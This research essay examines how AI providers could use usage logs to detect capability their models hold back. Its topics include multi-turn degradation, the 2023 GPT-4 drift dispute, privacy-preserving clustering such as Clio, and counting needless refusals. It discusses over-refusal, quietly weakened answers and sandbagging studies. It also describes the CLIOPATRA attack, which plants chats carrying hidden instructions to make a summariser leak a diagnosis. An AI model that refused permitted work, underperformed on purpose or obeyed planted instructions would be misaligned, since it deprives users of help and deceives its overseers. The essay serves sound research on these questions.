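# Using Real-World Usage Data to Find Capability an AI Model Holds Back

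## What it means for a model to hold back, and why usage might show it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes gives a worse answer than it could have. It may refuse a harmless request, stop halfway through a job, or reply at once to a question that needed working out. Held-back capability is the help that a model could have given on a request, with the same information and under conditions its provider could supply, but did not give. Providers' usage logs are one place to look for it. These are stored records of real conversations and of sessions in which a model acts as an agent and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Held-back capability matters to users because they get less help than the model could give. It also matters to safety researchers because developers decide how heavily to guard a model partly by measuring what it can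 do, and that measurement will be too low if the model does less than it can.

A school arithmetic problem shows the effect. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. This is easy for a model that gets all the facts in one message. But a user might first ask how long Jay needs to get ready, then mention the 20 an hour, then the target, and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will probably say three hours (60 divided by 20), and it may then adjust that answer when it should start again.

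Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used this problem to illustrate a larger experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a second model, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, average performance was 90% when the model got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it got the same content piece by piece. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. The models tended to offer full solutions too early, fill in missing details with wrong guesses, and rely on their own earlier attempts. Real users might fare worse than the simulated one, which always supplied every fact eventually and seldom strayed from the subject.

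### The gap as a comparison

Whether a model held back is a question about what would have happened otherwise. Write *x* for the request together with everything the user has supplied, *c₀* for the conditions under which the model actually replied, and *c* for some other conditions that the provider could have arranged. With *q* for the quality of a reply, the gap is

gap(*x*, *c*) = E[*q* | *x*, *c*] − E[*q* | *x*, *c₀*]

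E is the average over many replies, because a model picks its words partly at random and its answers to the same request vary. In the snowball case, *c₀* is the piecemeal conversation. *c* could be software that restates, at every turn, everything the user has said so far, one of the remedies Laban and colleagues tried. If such a remedy recovered the whole loss, the average gap in their experiment would be 25 points.

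The user has to give the model the same information in both of the conditions being compared. Suppose someone asks why a program crashes and leaves out the error message. If the answer improves after they paste it in, that is evidence that error messages are useful, but little evidence about the model. An instruction to think step by step contains no facts about the problem, so adding it to one condition keeps the comparison fair.

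It is harder to decide which conditions count as feasible. Researchers use the word elicitation for getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes methods ranging from carefully crafted prompts to external tools. More reasoning and further training also count. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), acknowledges that "there will always be some way of improving the model's capability", and cites a case in which tools and written-out reasoning, among other techniques, raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. For dangerous capabilities, the plan sets the bar at the effort a motivated bad actor would make. For everyday help, a lower bar makes more sense: what a provider could offer ordinary users within its own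 rules. Without the limit set by those rules, every proper refusal to help someone commit a poisoning would count as an enormous gap. People will still draw the line in different places, so a claimed gap means little unless the conditions, *c*, are stated with it.

### Causes that look alike in a log

A three-line reply to a request that seemed to need a page could have at least five different causes.

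A model may do little because the user asked for little. If the user wanted three lines, a three-line answer is not a shortfall. If the user wanted a page but typed only six words, there may well be a shortfall, since the model could have asked a question before answering. Studies of conversation logs have found that requests with missing details are common. Capability overhang is a related shortfall across whole populations, the gap between what available models can do and what people use them for. Logs are poor evidence of this gap because they don't include the requests people never made.

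A model may hold back because of its harness, the software that turns it into a product. The harness includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually does not see), the tools, the handling of memory, and the default settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and model together. One of the most consequential settings is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts, though some models also adjust the amount themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the screen appear frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had found slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks.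 Users complained, and the company reversed the change in April. The same model was available at a higher setting throughout, so this was held-back capability by the definition above, even though a sensible engineer might have made the same trade of quality for speed.

A safeguard can also block or weaken a reply. This is called over-refusal when the provider's own rules allow the request, and the term covers partial answers as well as flat refusals. An analyst can find flat refusals by searching for apologies, but a reply that omits the useful part without notice is much harder to spot.

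Training also leaves habits behind, such as stopping early or hedging. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-4 on about 1,500 opinion-poll questions. The March 2023 version answered 97.6% of them and the June version 22.1%. In the paper's example, the June version calls the question subjective and replies that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. OpenAI may have intended such refusals, or they may have been a by-product of training aimed at something else. The replies alone do not show which, so it is easy to confuse a habit with a safeguard.

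The last possibility is sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, in which the model does worse than it can because that serves some end. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform as stand-ins for models that really sandbag. Their paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describes elicitation as removing underperformance whether its source is sandbagging or something benign. So a reply that improves under better conditions is evidence that the model had been doing worse than it can, but is not by itself evidence of a motive.

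The same three lines could also come from a model that isn't holding back, either because it can't do the task under any feasible conditions or because the sample was unlucky. Suppose a model succeeds at a task three times in four under all conditions. Its gap is zero, yet a quarter of its logged replies are failures, and a rerun of a failed request (a new reply, with the earlier conversation unchanged) will succeed three times in four. Rerunning many times and keeping the best reply is even more misleading. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and an analyst who looked only at the best attempt would conclude that it had been able to do the job all along. The formula therefore compares averages.

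Luck and holding back can overlap, though. Laban and colleagues split performance into aptitude, how well a model does in its best conversations, and unreliability, the difference between its best and its worst. When instructions came piecemeal, the models' aptitude fell only slightly, but they became far less reliable. Any one bad reply was bad luck in a sense, but the gap is real because the conditions made bad replies more common and so lowered the average.

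### Behaviour and capability: the GPT-4 dispute of 2023

A public argument in the summer of 2023 shows how easily people mistake a change in what a model does for a change in what it can do. Many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some suspected OpenAI of degrading it to save money, which the company denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. They reported in July, in the first release of their paper, that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

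Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University answered in an essay, Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would score 100% and one that always guessed "composite" would score 0%. They ran the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite, so neither was really testing for divisors. They argued more broadly that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers do not repeat, and that the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring out or suppress a capability. On this view, one should expect behaviour to shift from month to month while capability stays much the same.

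In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to the 500 primes and still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is close to chance. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it.

The 84% may not represent much ability. The new composites were drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of such composites end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out numbers with small factors, which would explain why the March model did very badly on their composites and fairly well on these. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and thought the logic was mostly sound, with slips in the arithmetic.

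The most useful comparison here is between two prompts given to the same model. The March version scored 59.6% when given only the question and 84.0% on the same questions when the prompt also asked it to think step by step. The extra instruction made no difference with the June version. The prime-number results don't show whether the June version had lost the ability or that particular prompt no longer brought it out.

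On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic checker could not run the code with those marks included. With the marks removed, the score rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. A company that counted failed runs in its logs would have seen failures rise sharply while the code itself was improving.

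In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found "no evidence of capability degradation", but that slightly different prompts were needed to get the capability out. A lost ability and a withheld one feel the same to users, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged that their finding is little comfort to people whose methods have just stopped working.

The distinction matters for logs because they record behaviour. Any claim about capability needs a second observation under other conditions, which published test results often cannot provide. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its test settings is only a claim about one configuration. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models that they audited disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

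### What logs offer, and what they lack

Conventional evaluations let the tester control the conditions, but they tend to target failures that their designers already have in mind. A sample of real conversations contains whatever people asked, in roughly the proportions in which they asked it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes this case for real traffic, and adds that it contains fewer cues that the model is being tested, which is a serious advantage if some models behave differently when tested. The Claude Code episode supports the point about coverage, because Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems that users were reporting.

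A model that underperforms only on a few unusual requests could go undetected even in a very large sample of usage. OpenAI's method replays past conversations with a new model, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

The more basic problem is that real tasks, such as a user's half-finished spreadsheet, don't come with a marking scheme as tests do. Analysts therefore often use a model judge, a language model that labels or scores other models' replies. A judge is cheap enough to read far more replies than people could, and it can handle open-ended work. But its verdicts vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises checking them closely against human experts and letting the judge return "unknown" when it has too little information. Scores can be misleading even when a test has a marking scheme. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%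 on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, in part because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, and reached 95% after researchers repaired the test and gave the model a less restrictive harness. Some of that difference was held-back capability and some was bad marking, but the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

Another kind of evidence is implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users do or write after a reply. Few users rate replies, and those who do are not typical, but many rephrase the question, correct the model or give up. These reactions can suggest that a reply was disappointing, but they do not establish that a better one was possible. To test that, an analyst needs to rerun the request under changed conditions. All of this requires access to private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside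 evaluators generally cannot get this evidence, so the companies whose models are in question are left to do most of the work.

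## Sampling and grouping conversations without exposing users

A provider needs a way to search its logs for held-back capability without having staff read people's conversations. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and no team could read more than a small fraction of the traffic anyway. In Anthropic's Clio system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only counts and descriptions of large groups of them. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives the design and most of the prompts. Anthropic built the system to study general usage and catch abuse, so it needs some adapting before it can find cases where the model helped poorly.

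### From conversations to named clusters

The first step is to draw a sample. An analyst can pick conversations at random, giving each the same chance of selection, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their general survey of a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in October 2024. Or the analyst can pick individual replies at random and take the conversation around each one, as they did for a comparison of languages that covered about 2.3 million conversations. Sampling by reply makes a conversation with forty replies much more likely to be included than one with two. Because someone who has to ask five times for the same thing produces a long conversation, this method makes such trouble look more common than it is. It also cuts the transcript off at the sampled reply, which may be just before the user complains.

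A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) then answers a set of questions about each conversation. Anthropic calls these questions facets. Ordinary code can handle some of them, such as the number of turns. For open-ended ones, such as what the user wanted overall, the prompt limits the answer to two sentences and forbids proper nouns, including names and places. One example answer in that prompt describes a user with a broken dishwasher and adds that it took several attempts to get the right answer, so a summary can record that the conversation went poorly as well as what it was about.

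Next, software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, each centred on a point. Anthropic does not publish *k*, because a spam operation could use it to estimate how much traffic would go unnoticed. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each group after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside. The comparison helps the model choose a name that distinguishes the group from its neighbours.

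Since there may be thousands of clusters, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude takes batches of about 40 neighbouring clusters, proposes broader categories for them, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames each category to fit its clusters. With *L* levels, each level has (*n*top / *n*base)^(1/(*L*−1)) times as many clusters as the level below, where *n*top and *n*base are the numbers of clusters at the top and bottom levels. With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, that factor is one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters.

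Before an analyst sees anything, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and Claude grades the description of each remaining cluster for privacy, from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio then removes those that fail.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) each. Reading the conversations accounts for $45 of that. By the same arithmetic, asking one more question about every conversation in a separate pass would add between $33 and $45, depending on the length of the answers. An analyst can afford to ask many questions at those prices, although a long agent session would cost many times more to read than a chat.

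### What the validation covered

To test the grouping, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages and ran Clio on them. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because Clio was given the 20 topics in advance and only needed to sort its own smaller clusters under them.

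Reviewers also checked real output by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The summaries' main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations that covered several topics. This is worrying when looking for withheld capability, because a summary could also leave out a request that the model skipped.

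These figures are mostly about topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them to support clusters that describe how the model behaved or how the user felt, which the original study did not validate. The closest thing to such validation is a check on the same 200 conversations, in which Claude's ratings of how worrying each one was had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Anyone using Claude to judge whether a task was finished would need to test those judgments separately.

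The privacy test had Claude grade the text at each stage. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained something that could identify a person or a small organisation. About 1.5% of summaries scored that low, and no final cluster description scored 3 or lower. (The paper's text gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations, but one of its tables gives 25,000.) The grader correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the team had made the privacy-violating ones by inserting fictional private details into harmless descriptions, and those details may be more obvious than what an attacker would leave.

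### Questions that would find a shortfall

Tamkin and colleagues mention colouring the map of clusters by the share of refusals, which is close to what a search for held-back capability needs. Anthropic has since regularly included questions about success in its research. For its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge its own success in each transcript. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives success rates for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where success means accomplishing what the person set out to do.

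A set of questions aimed at held-back capability might look like this:

| Question put to each conversation | Answers allowed |
|---|---|
| Did the user get what they asked for? | Fully; partly; no; cannot tell |
| Did the assistant decline, stop early or leave out part of the request? | No; declined openly; stopped early; left something out without saying so; cannot tell |
| How many times did the user repeat a request without adding new information? | A number |
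| What did the user ask for and not get? | Two sentences, or "nothing" |

The condition in the third question excludes users who forgot to mention something. The fourth question works best when applied only to conversations selected using the earlier answers.

The "cannot tell" and "nothing" options matter because a model that has to answer will do so even when the conversation gives it no basis. In Anthropic's invented example, Claude is asked about every user's attitude to running and might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sedentary activities. Similarly, a model asked to criticise each conversation will find a fault in all of them. The naming step can then exaggerate the fault, because its prompts favour names that clearly describe harm. Anthropic warns that a correct answer given without hedging may end up under the label "overconfidence".

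Anthropic recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is, and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. So the analyst would cluster conversations by task, then calculate each cluster's shortfall rate, the share of conversations in which users got only part of what they asked for. If 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each all have a true shortfall rate of 5%, about 28 will still show a rate of 10% or more by chance. The analyst should therefore check that a high rate recurs in a fresh sample before trying to explain it. Two clustering runs on the same data will also divide it differently.

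Comparisons between languages have a further complication, which is that speakers of different languages ask for different things. Suppose that 4% of coding requests and 12% of requests for legal advice go unfinished, in English and Japanese alike. If coding makes up 80% of the English requests and 40% of the Japanese ones, and legal advice makes up the rest, the overall rates will be 5.6% and 8.8%. The model would look worse in Japanese even though it treats the two languages identically. The usual remedy is to apply the same mix of tasks to both:

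adjusted rate for language *l* = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *r*ₖₗ

Here *r*ₖₗ is the shortfall rate for task *k* in language *l*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that task, which is the same for every language. If a gap remains after this adjustment, the analyst can use it to decide where to run a controlled comparison. The comparison is still necessary because the tasks within a cluster may be harder in one language than in the other.

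A Google study came close to measuring whether users had to push the model. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images into roughly 800 clusters and compared them on 21 yes-or-no features. One feature was the "full reprompt", where the user discards the picture and asks again in the same or nearly the same words. In clusters about social media trends, full reprompts were about twice as common as requests for small changes. Cambodia had the highest rate of full reprompts, at 21.2% of conversations, and tenth-placed Somalia had 16.7%.

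Those rates are not a reliable ranking of how disappointed users were. Someone making a joke picture may ask for another version just for fun, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues suggest that local trends or differences in who uses Gemini could explain the gaps between countries. They also analyzed only what people typed, not the images. A search for held-back capability has to examine the model's replies too, because the same request can follow a good answer or a bad one.

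### Long agent sessions

These methods were developed for chats, where a person and a model take turns. In a session with an agent such as Claude Code, however, a single instruction may start hours of work. Anthropic changed its methods to account for this in the June 2026 Economic Index, its recurring report on how people use Claude.

The new version labels what each conversation produced, using more than 30 categories such as documents, explanations and apps. Claude identified an output in 93% of conversations in the chat product and in Cowork, an agent for general office work. The other 7% did not necessarily fail, and a document that was produced may be only half finished. But the label lets an analyst compare what the user requested with what they received. For example, it can show that someone asked for a working app and got an explanation of how to build one, which a summary of the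 topic would not reveal.

Anthropic also reports results separately for different products, which is essential for any question about pushing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Thirteen rounds may just be how people like to write in a chat window, whereas a second prompt in Claude Code could mean that the agent stopped too soon. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, also handles 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, so differences between products in the raw data partly reflect differences between models.

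The new system also samples conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition relied on a seven-day sample. A week-long sample could miss a temporary change like the cut in Claude Code's default reasoning effort in spring 2026, while a daily series could show roughly when unfinished tasks began to rise. The analyst would have to compare weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends, since personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

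### What the privacy design costs

Minimum cluster sizes hide rare failures. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample is 250,000, a failure that affects fewer than one conversation in 5,000 cannot form its own cluster, even if Clio groups every instance perfectly. Anthropic merges some undersized clusters, so the failure may still appear, but in a group that also contains other things. Fixed questions help with failures that are spread thinly across many subjects. If the model stops early in one conversation in a hundred whatever the task, a count of "stopped early" will show it, though no topic cluster will. But someone has to think of the question beforehand, whereas Clio's great attraction was that it could find problems nobody had thought of.

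An analyst who finds a strange cluster usually can't read the conversations in it. This caused trouble in a 2026 Anthropic pilot, where teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used their own questions to analyse about 250,000 conversations. The teams first tested their questions on a public dataset where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had spoiled the results.

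The restriction on reading conversations is a policy, and Anthropic relaxes it for some purposes. When it uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the size minimums and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A provider could let a similarly small team read a sample from a suspicious cluster of unfinished tasks, although users might find that harder to accept than a search for spammers. A provider could also follow up a cluster without reading any conversations. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a member of Anthropic's team as saying that, to reduce refusals, the company looks at the topics in Clio, then hires people to write new examples in those areas and generates others artificially. Such examples can show whether a model handles a type of request badly, but not whether Clio described the original conversations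 correctly.

The labels may also be wrong because the labeller shares the fault it is supposed to detect. If a model gives a shallow answer because it misjudged how much the question needed, a related model reading the transcript may make the same mistake and mark the request as fully met. For example, a market report may leave out the competitor whose accounts were hardest to find, and the labeller will not detect the omission unless it has information that the competitor exists. Counts based on these labels will probably overrepresent failures that are visible in the transcript.

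Clio's validation gives mixed evidence on whether a model labels harmful conversations less accurately. Its accuracy dropped from 94% to 84% on artificial conversations about harmful subjects, and Tamkin and colleagues thought this was partly because Claude was evasive, both when labelling the conversations and when writing them. But when human reviewers checked summaries of real conversations, they found slightly more of them accurate for conversations that safety filters had flagged (98%) than for a random selection (93%). A stronger labeller from another company might miss different things, but the provider would then be sending private conversations to a competitor. Statistical methods can correct for labelling errors, but they need a set of conversations that someone trustworthy has read.

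### Attacks on Clio

Clio combines several rules of thumb to protect privacy, with no proof that the combination works. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to break these protections in their own copy of Clio. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker writes chats that mention the same details, so that Clio will group them with the target's chat, and hides instructions in them that tell the summarising model to state the disease. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 of these chats. Clio then shows the cluster only if at least one other chat joins it, so if the cluster appears, the attacker can be fairly sure that it contains the target's chat.

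The researchers tested the attack on 100 invented medical chats, mixing each with 1,000 real conversations. With Claude models running Clio, the best version of the attack identified the correct disease for 39% of targets, while a model guessing from the known details alone was right for 22%. With the open-weight Qwen models, the attack's success rate reached 81%, although the abstract gives a lower maximum of 65%. When the attacker could decline to guess, every guess it made was correct with three of the four model families.

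In the runs where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 cluster descriptions revealed the disease, and the privacy grader failed none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names or addresses and that age and gender are common information. The attack weakened as the sample grew: with Claude models and five known symptoms, it exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 chats and 2% among 100,000.

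Anthropic had a group at Imperial College London try to re-identify people from the clusters it published after the 2026 pilot. In two weeks the group identified nobody, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test did not cover attackers who plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting possible but very impractical, because it announces the sampling period only afterwards and planted conversations would also have to be randomly selected.

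Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument on the practical point. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, an attacker would need to plant around 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. But that protection comes from the sampling, and the experiments give little reason to trust the grader or the instruction to leave out private details. After the Imperial College exercise, Anthropic said it would substantially raise its minimum cluster sizes, which will hide more of the rare failures.

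### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the rules of thumb with a mathematical guarantee. Take two collections of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one of them has an extra conversation. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the published results would have been almost as likely without your conversation as with it, so they can reveal almost nothing about it. If δ is zero, an ε of 0.04 lets these two probabilities differ by up to about 4%. An ε of 25 guarantees very little, because it lets them differ by a factor of up to 72 billion.

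Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, *Urania*, at Google. It adds random noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts each cluster's members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that describes the cluster receives only the keywords with the highest totals, not the conversations or their summaries, so planted instructions cannot reach the description. The ε for the whole system is the sum of the ε values for its steps.

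This protection removes some topics from the results. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those of a simplified Clio on the same public conversations. The overlap was 0.91 with no noise, 0.72 at their weakest privacy setting, and 0.08 at their strongest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They could not tell which topics were missing. A model judge chose Urania's descriptions over the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, but it rated both below 1.4 out of 5 on average, so this result is weak evidence of Urania's quality.

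Differential privacy degrades simple counts far less than descriptions. At the setting that Liu and colleagues used for cluster sizes (ε = 1), the noise typically shifts a count by one or two conversations, which matters for a count of 5 but not for one of 5,000. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could therefore publish their comparison of image requests with a total ε of at most 0.04. This is another reason to look for held-back capability by asking fixed questions of very large samples. Differential privacy is much less suited to discovering unexpected kinds of failure, because a keyword for the failure would have to be common enough to get onto the list.

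Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania made as vulnerable as possible. At an ε of 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, depending on the models. At an ε of 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Real deployments use much smaller values of ε. Urania's guarantee covers only single conversations, so someone who discusses the same illness in thirty of them has weaker protection than the formula indicates. Google researchers have continued to work on the problem, and one of their 2026 systems, CALLIOPE, doesn't use embeddings.

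### Public datasets, and who is missing

Researchers outside AI companies mostly use public collections of conversations, which they can read in full. WildChat contains about a million conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for free through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about as many, from a website where visitors compared different models. ShareLM combines existing public datasets with chats that volunteers donate through a browser extension.

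How each dataset was collected affects what it contains. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that coding made up 15–25% of both, which is unsurprising given who is likely to find such pages. A large share of WildChat consisted of requests for prompts to paste into the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people tested what the models could or would do, including a large cluster of attempts to get abusive content. A high refusal rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M might therefore reflect what its visitors asked for more than how cautious the models were. WildChat's maintainers have also removed some sensitive conversations, which may include the medical and legal questions where one might look for excessive caution. Both datasets mainly contain conversations with models that have long been out of date.

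Company logs also have gaps. The Clio study and the 2026 pilot both left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through their own software. For Claude Code, the pilot included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. These limits probably exclude much of the most demanding professional work. Clio and Urania also treat each conversation separately, so a user who gives up and tries again in a new window an hour later will look like two unrelated people, one of whom may have got what they wanted.

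The June 2026 Economic Index shows how far users can differ from the public. Anthropic linked survey answers to the usage records of about 9,700 people. Around 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Some of that imbalance comes from who chooses to answer surveys, although the computing share was similar in Claude usage generally. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. This sensibly reduces noise in its estimates, but it would exclude a person who tried Claude twice, got poor answers and went elsewhere.

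## Finding needless refusals and weakened answers

Flat refusals are easy to find in a log, but deciding whether a refusal was needless is harder. The analyst first finds the replies that gave the user nothing or less than they asked for, then compares each one with the provider's written rules and estimates how many of the requests those rules allowed.

### Detecting refusals, omissions and substitutions

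Some refusals come from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic attached several new ones to Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. When a classifier blocks a request from a developer's software, the software receives a refusal labelled with a category, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. An analyst can count these blocks without reading any conversations.

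Finding refusals that the model writes itself requires a judge, because a search for apologies flags some replies that aren't refusals and misses some that are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a test reply in which the model declined to give an injection dose and then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. A search would count that as a refusal, but Anthropic's grading counted it as too much help. In another test, the model helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule that would have disguised the accounts as independent voices. Anthropic's reviewers approved of this partial answer. A judge should therefore split each request into parts and mark each part as answered, openly declined, or missing without explanation.

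Warnings need a similar check. If the answer would be complete without them, they only add some reading time. A reply that gives warnings in place of content is a partial answer.

An analyst can find substitutions by comparing the model the user chose with the model that wrote each reply. When a classifier fires in Claude's apps, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains. One trigger can weaken many replies, so a count of triggers will understate the effect. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so the cause may be something the user never typed.

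A substitution or weakened answer is much harder to detect from outside when the user gets no notice. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, a paragraph in its 319-page system card disclosed that the model would quietly give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Someone reading a transcript could not have told such an answer from an ordinary mediocre one.

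AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and two days after the launch Anthropic amended the system card so that these requests would go visibly to Opus. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, whereas the company could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Its claim about false positives is difficult to check, because users who don't know that an answer has been weakened can't report the mistake.

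### Which rules to judge by

A general usage policy is often too vague to settle whether a particular block was needless. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a more detailed list with four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, covert control of other people's machines | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can identify trustworthy users |
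| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The third row reflects what Anthropic calls a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin also extends into the benign category, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

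So a blocked debugging question can be a mistake according to the published list even when the classifier is working as its designers intended. It makes sense to count these blocks as over-refusal, because Anthropic says it would prefer to allow those uses. Blocking a penetration tester who has a client's permission is not over-refusal, because the rules exclude the request even though the tester is harmless. An analyst who wants to count such blocks too should report them separately.

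### Estimating how many were needless

Suppose a provider blocks 5,000 of 100,000 requests, and reviewers find that the rules allowed 4,000 of the blocked ones. Then 80% of the blocks were needless. But if the rules also allowed all 95,000 requests that went through, only about 4% of allowed requests (4,000 of 99,000) were blocked. People call both numbers a false-positive rate, so a company can report whichever looks better.

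Where a model judge does the reviewing, its own errors matter a great deal, because needless refusals are rare. If the judge catches a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly marks a share *f* of the other replies, then

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a judge marks 3% of replies, catches 80% of real cases (*s*) and wrongly marks 1% of the rest (*f*), the true rate is about 2.5%, and around a third of the marked replies are mistakes. To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to read a sample that includes replies the judge did not mark.

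Anthropic used real traffic in this way to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers. It sampled requests that users had sent to two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a model judge to select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than the classifiers for two less capable models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The comparison is fair in that each set of classifiers received the same requests, but it depends on the judge recognising defensive work. A judge that rejects sessions for containing the same phrases that trigger the classifiers would leave out some of the sessions most likely to be wrongly blocked.

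### Harmless requests that Clio found

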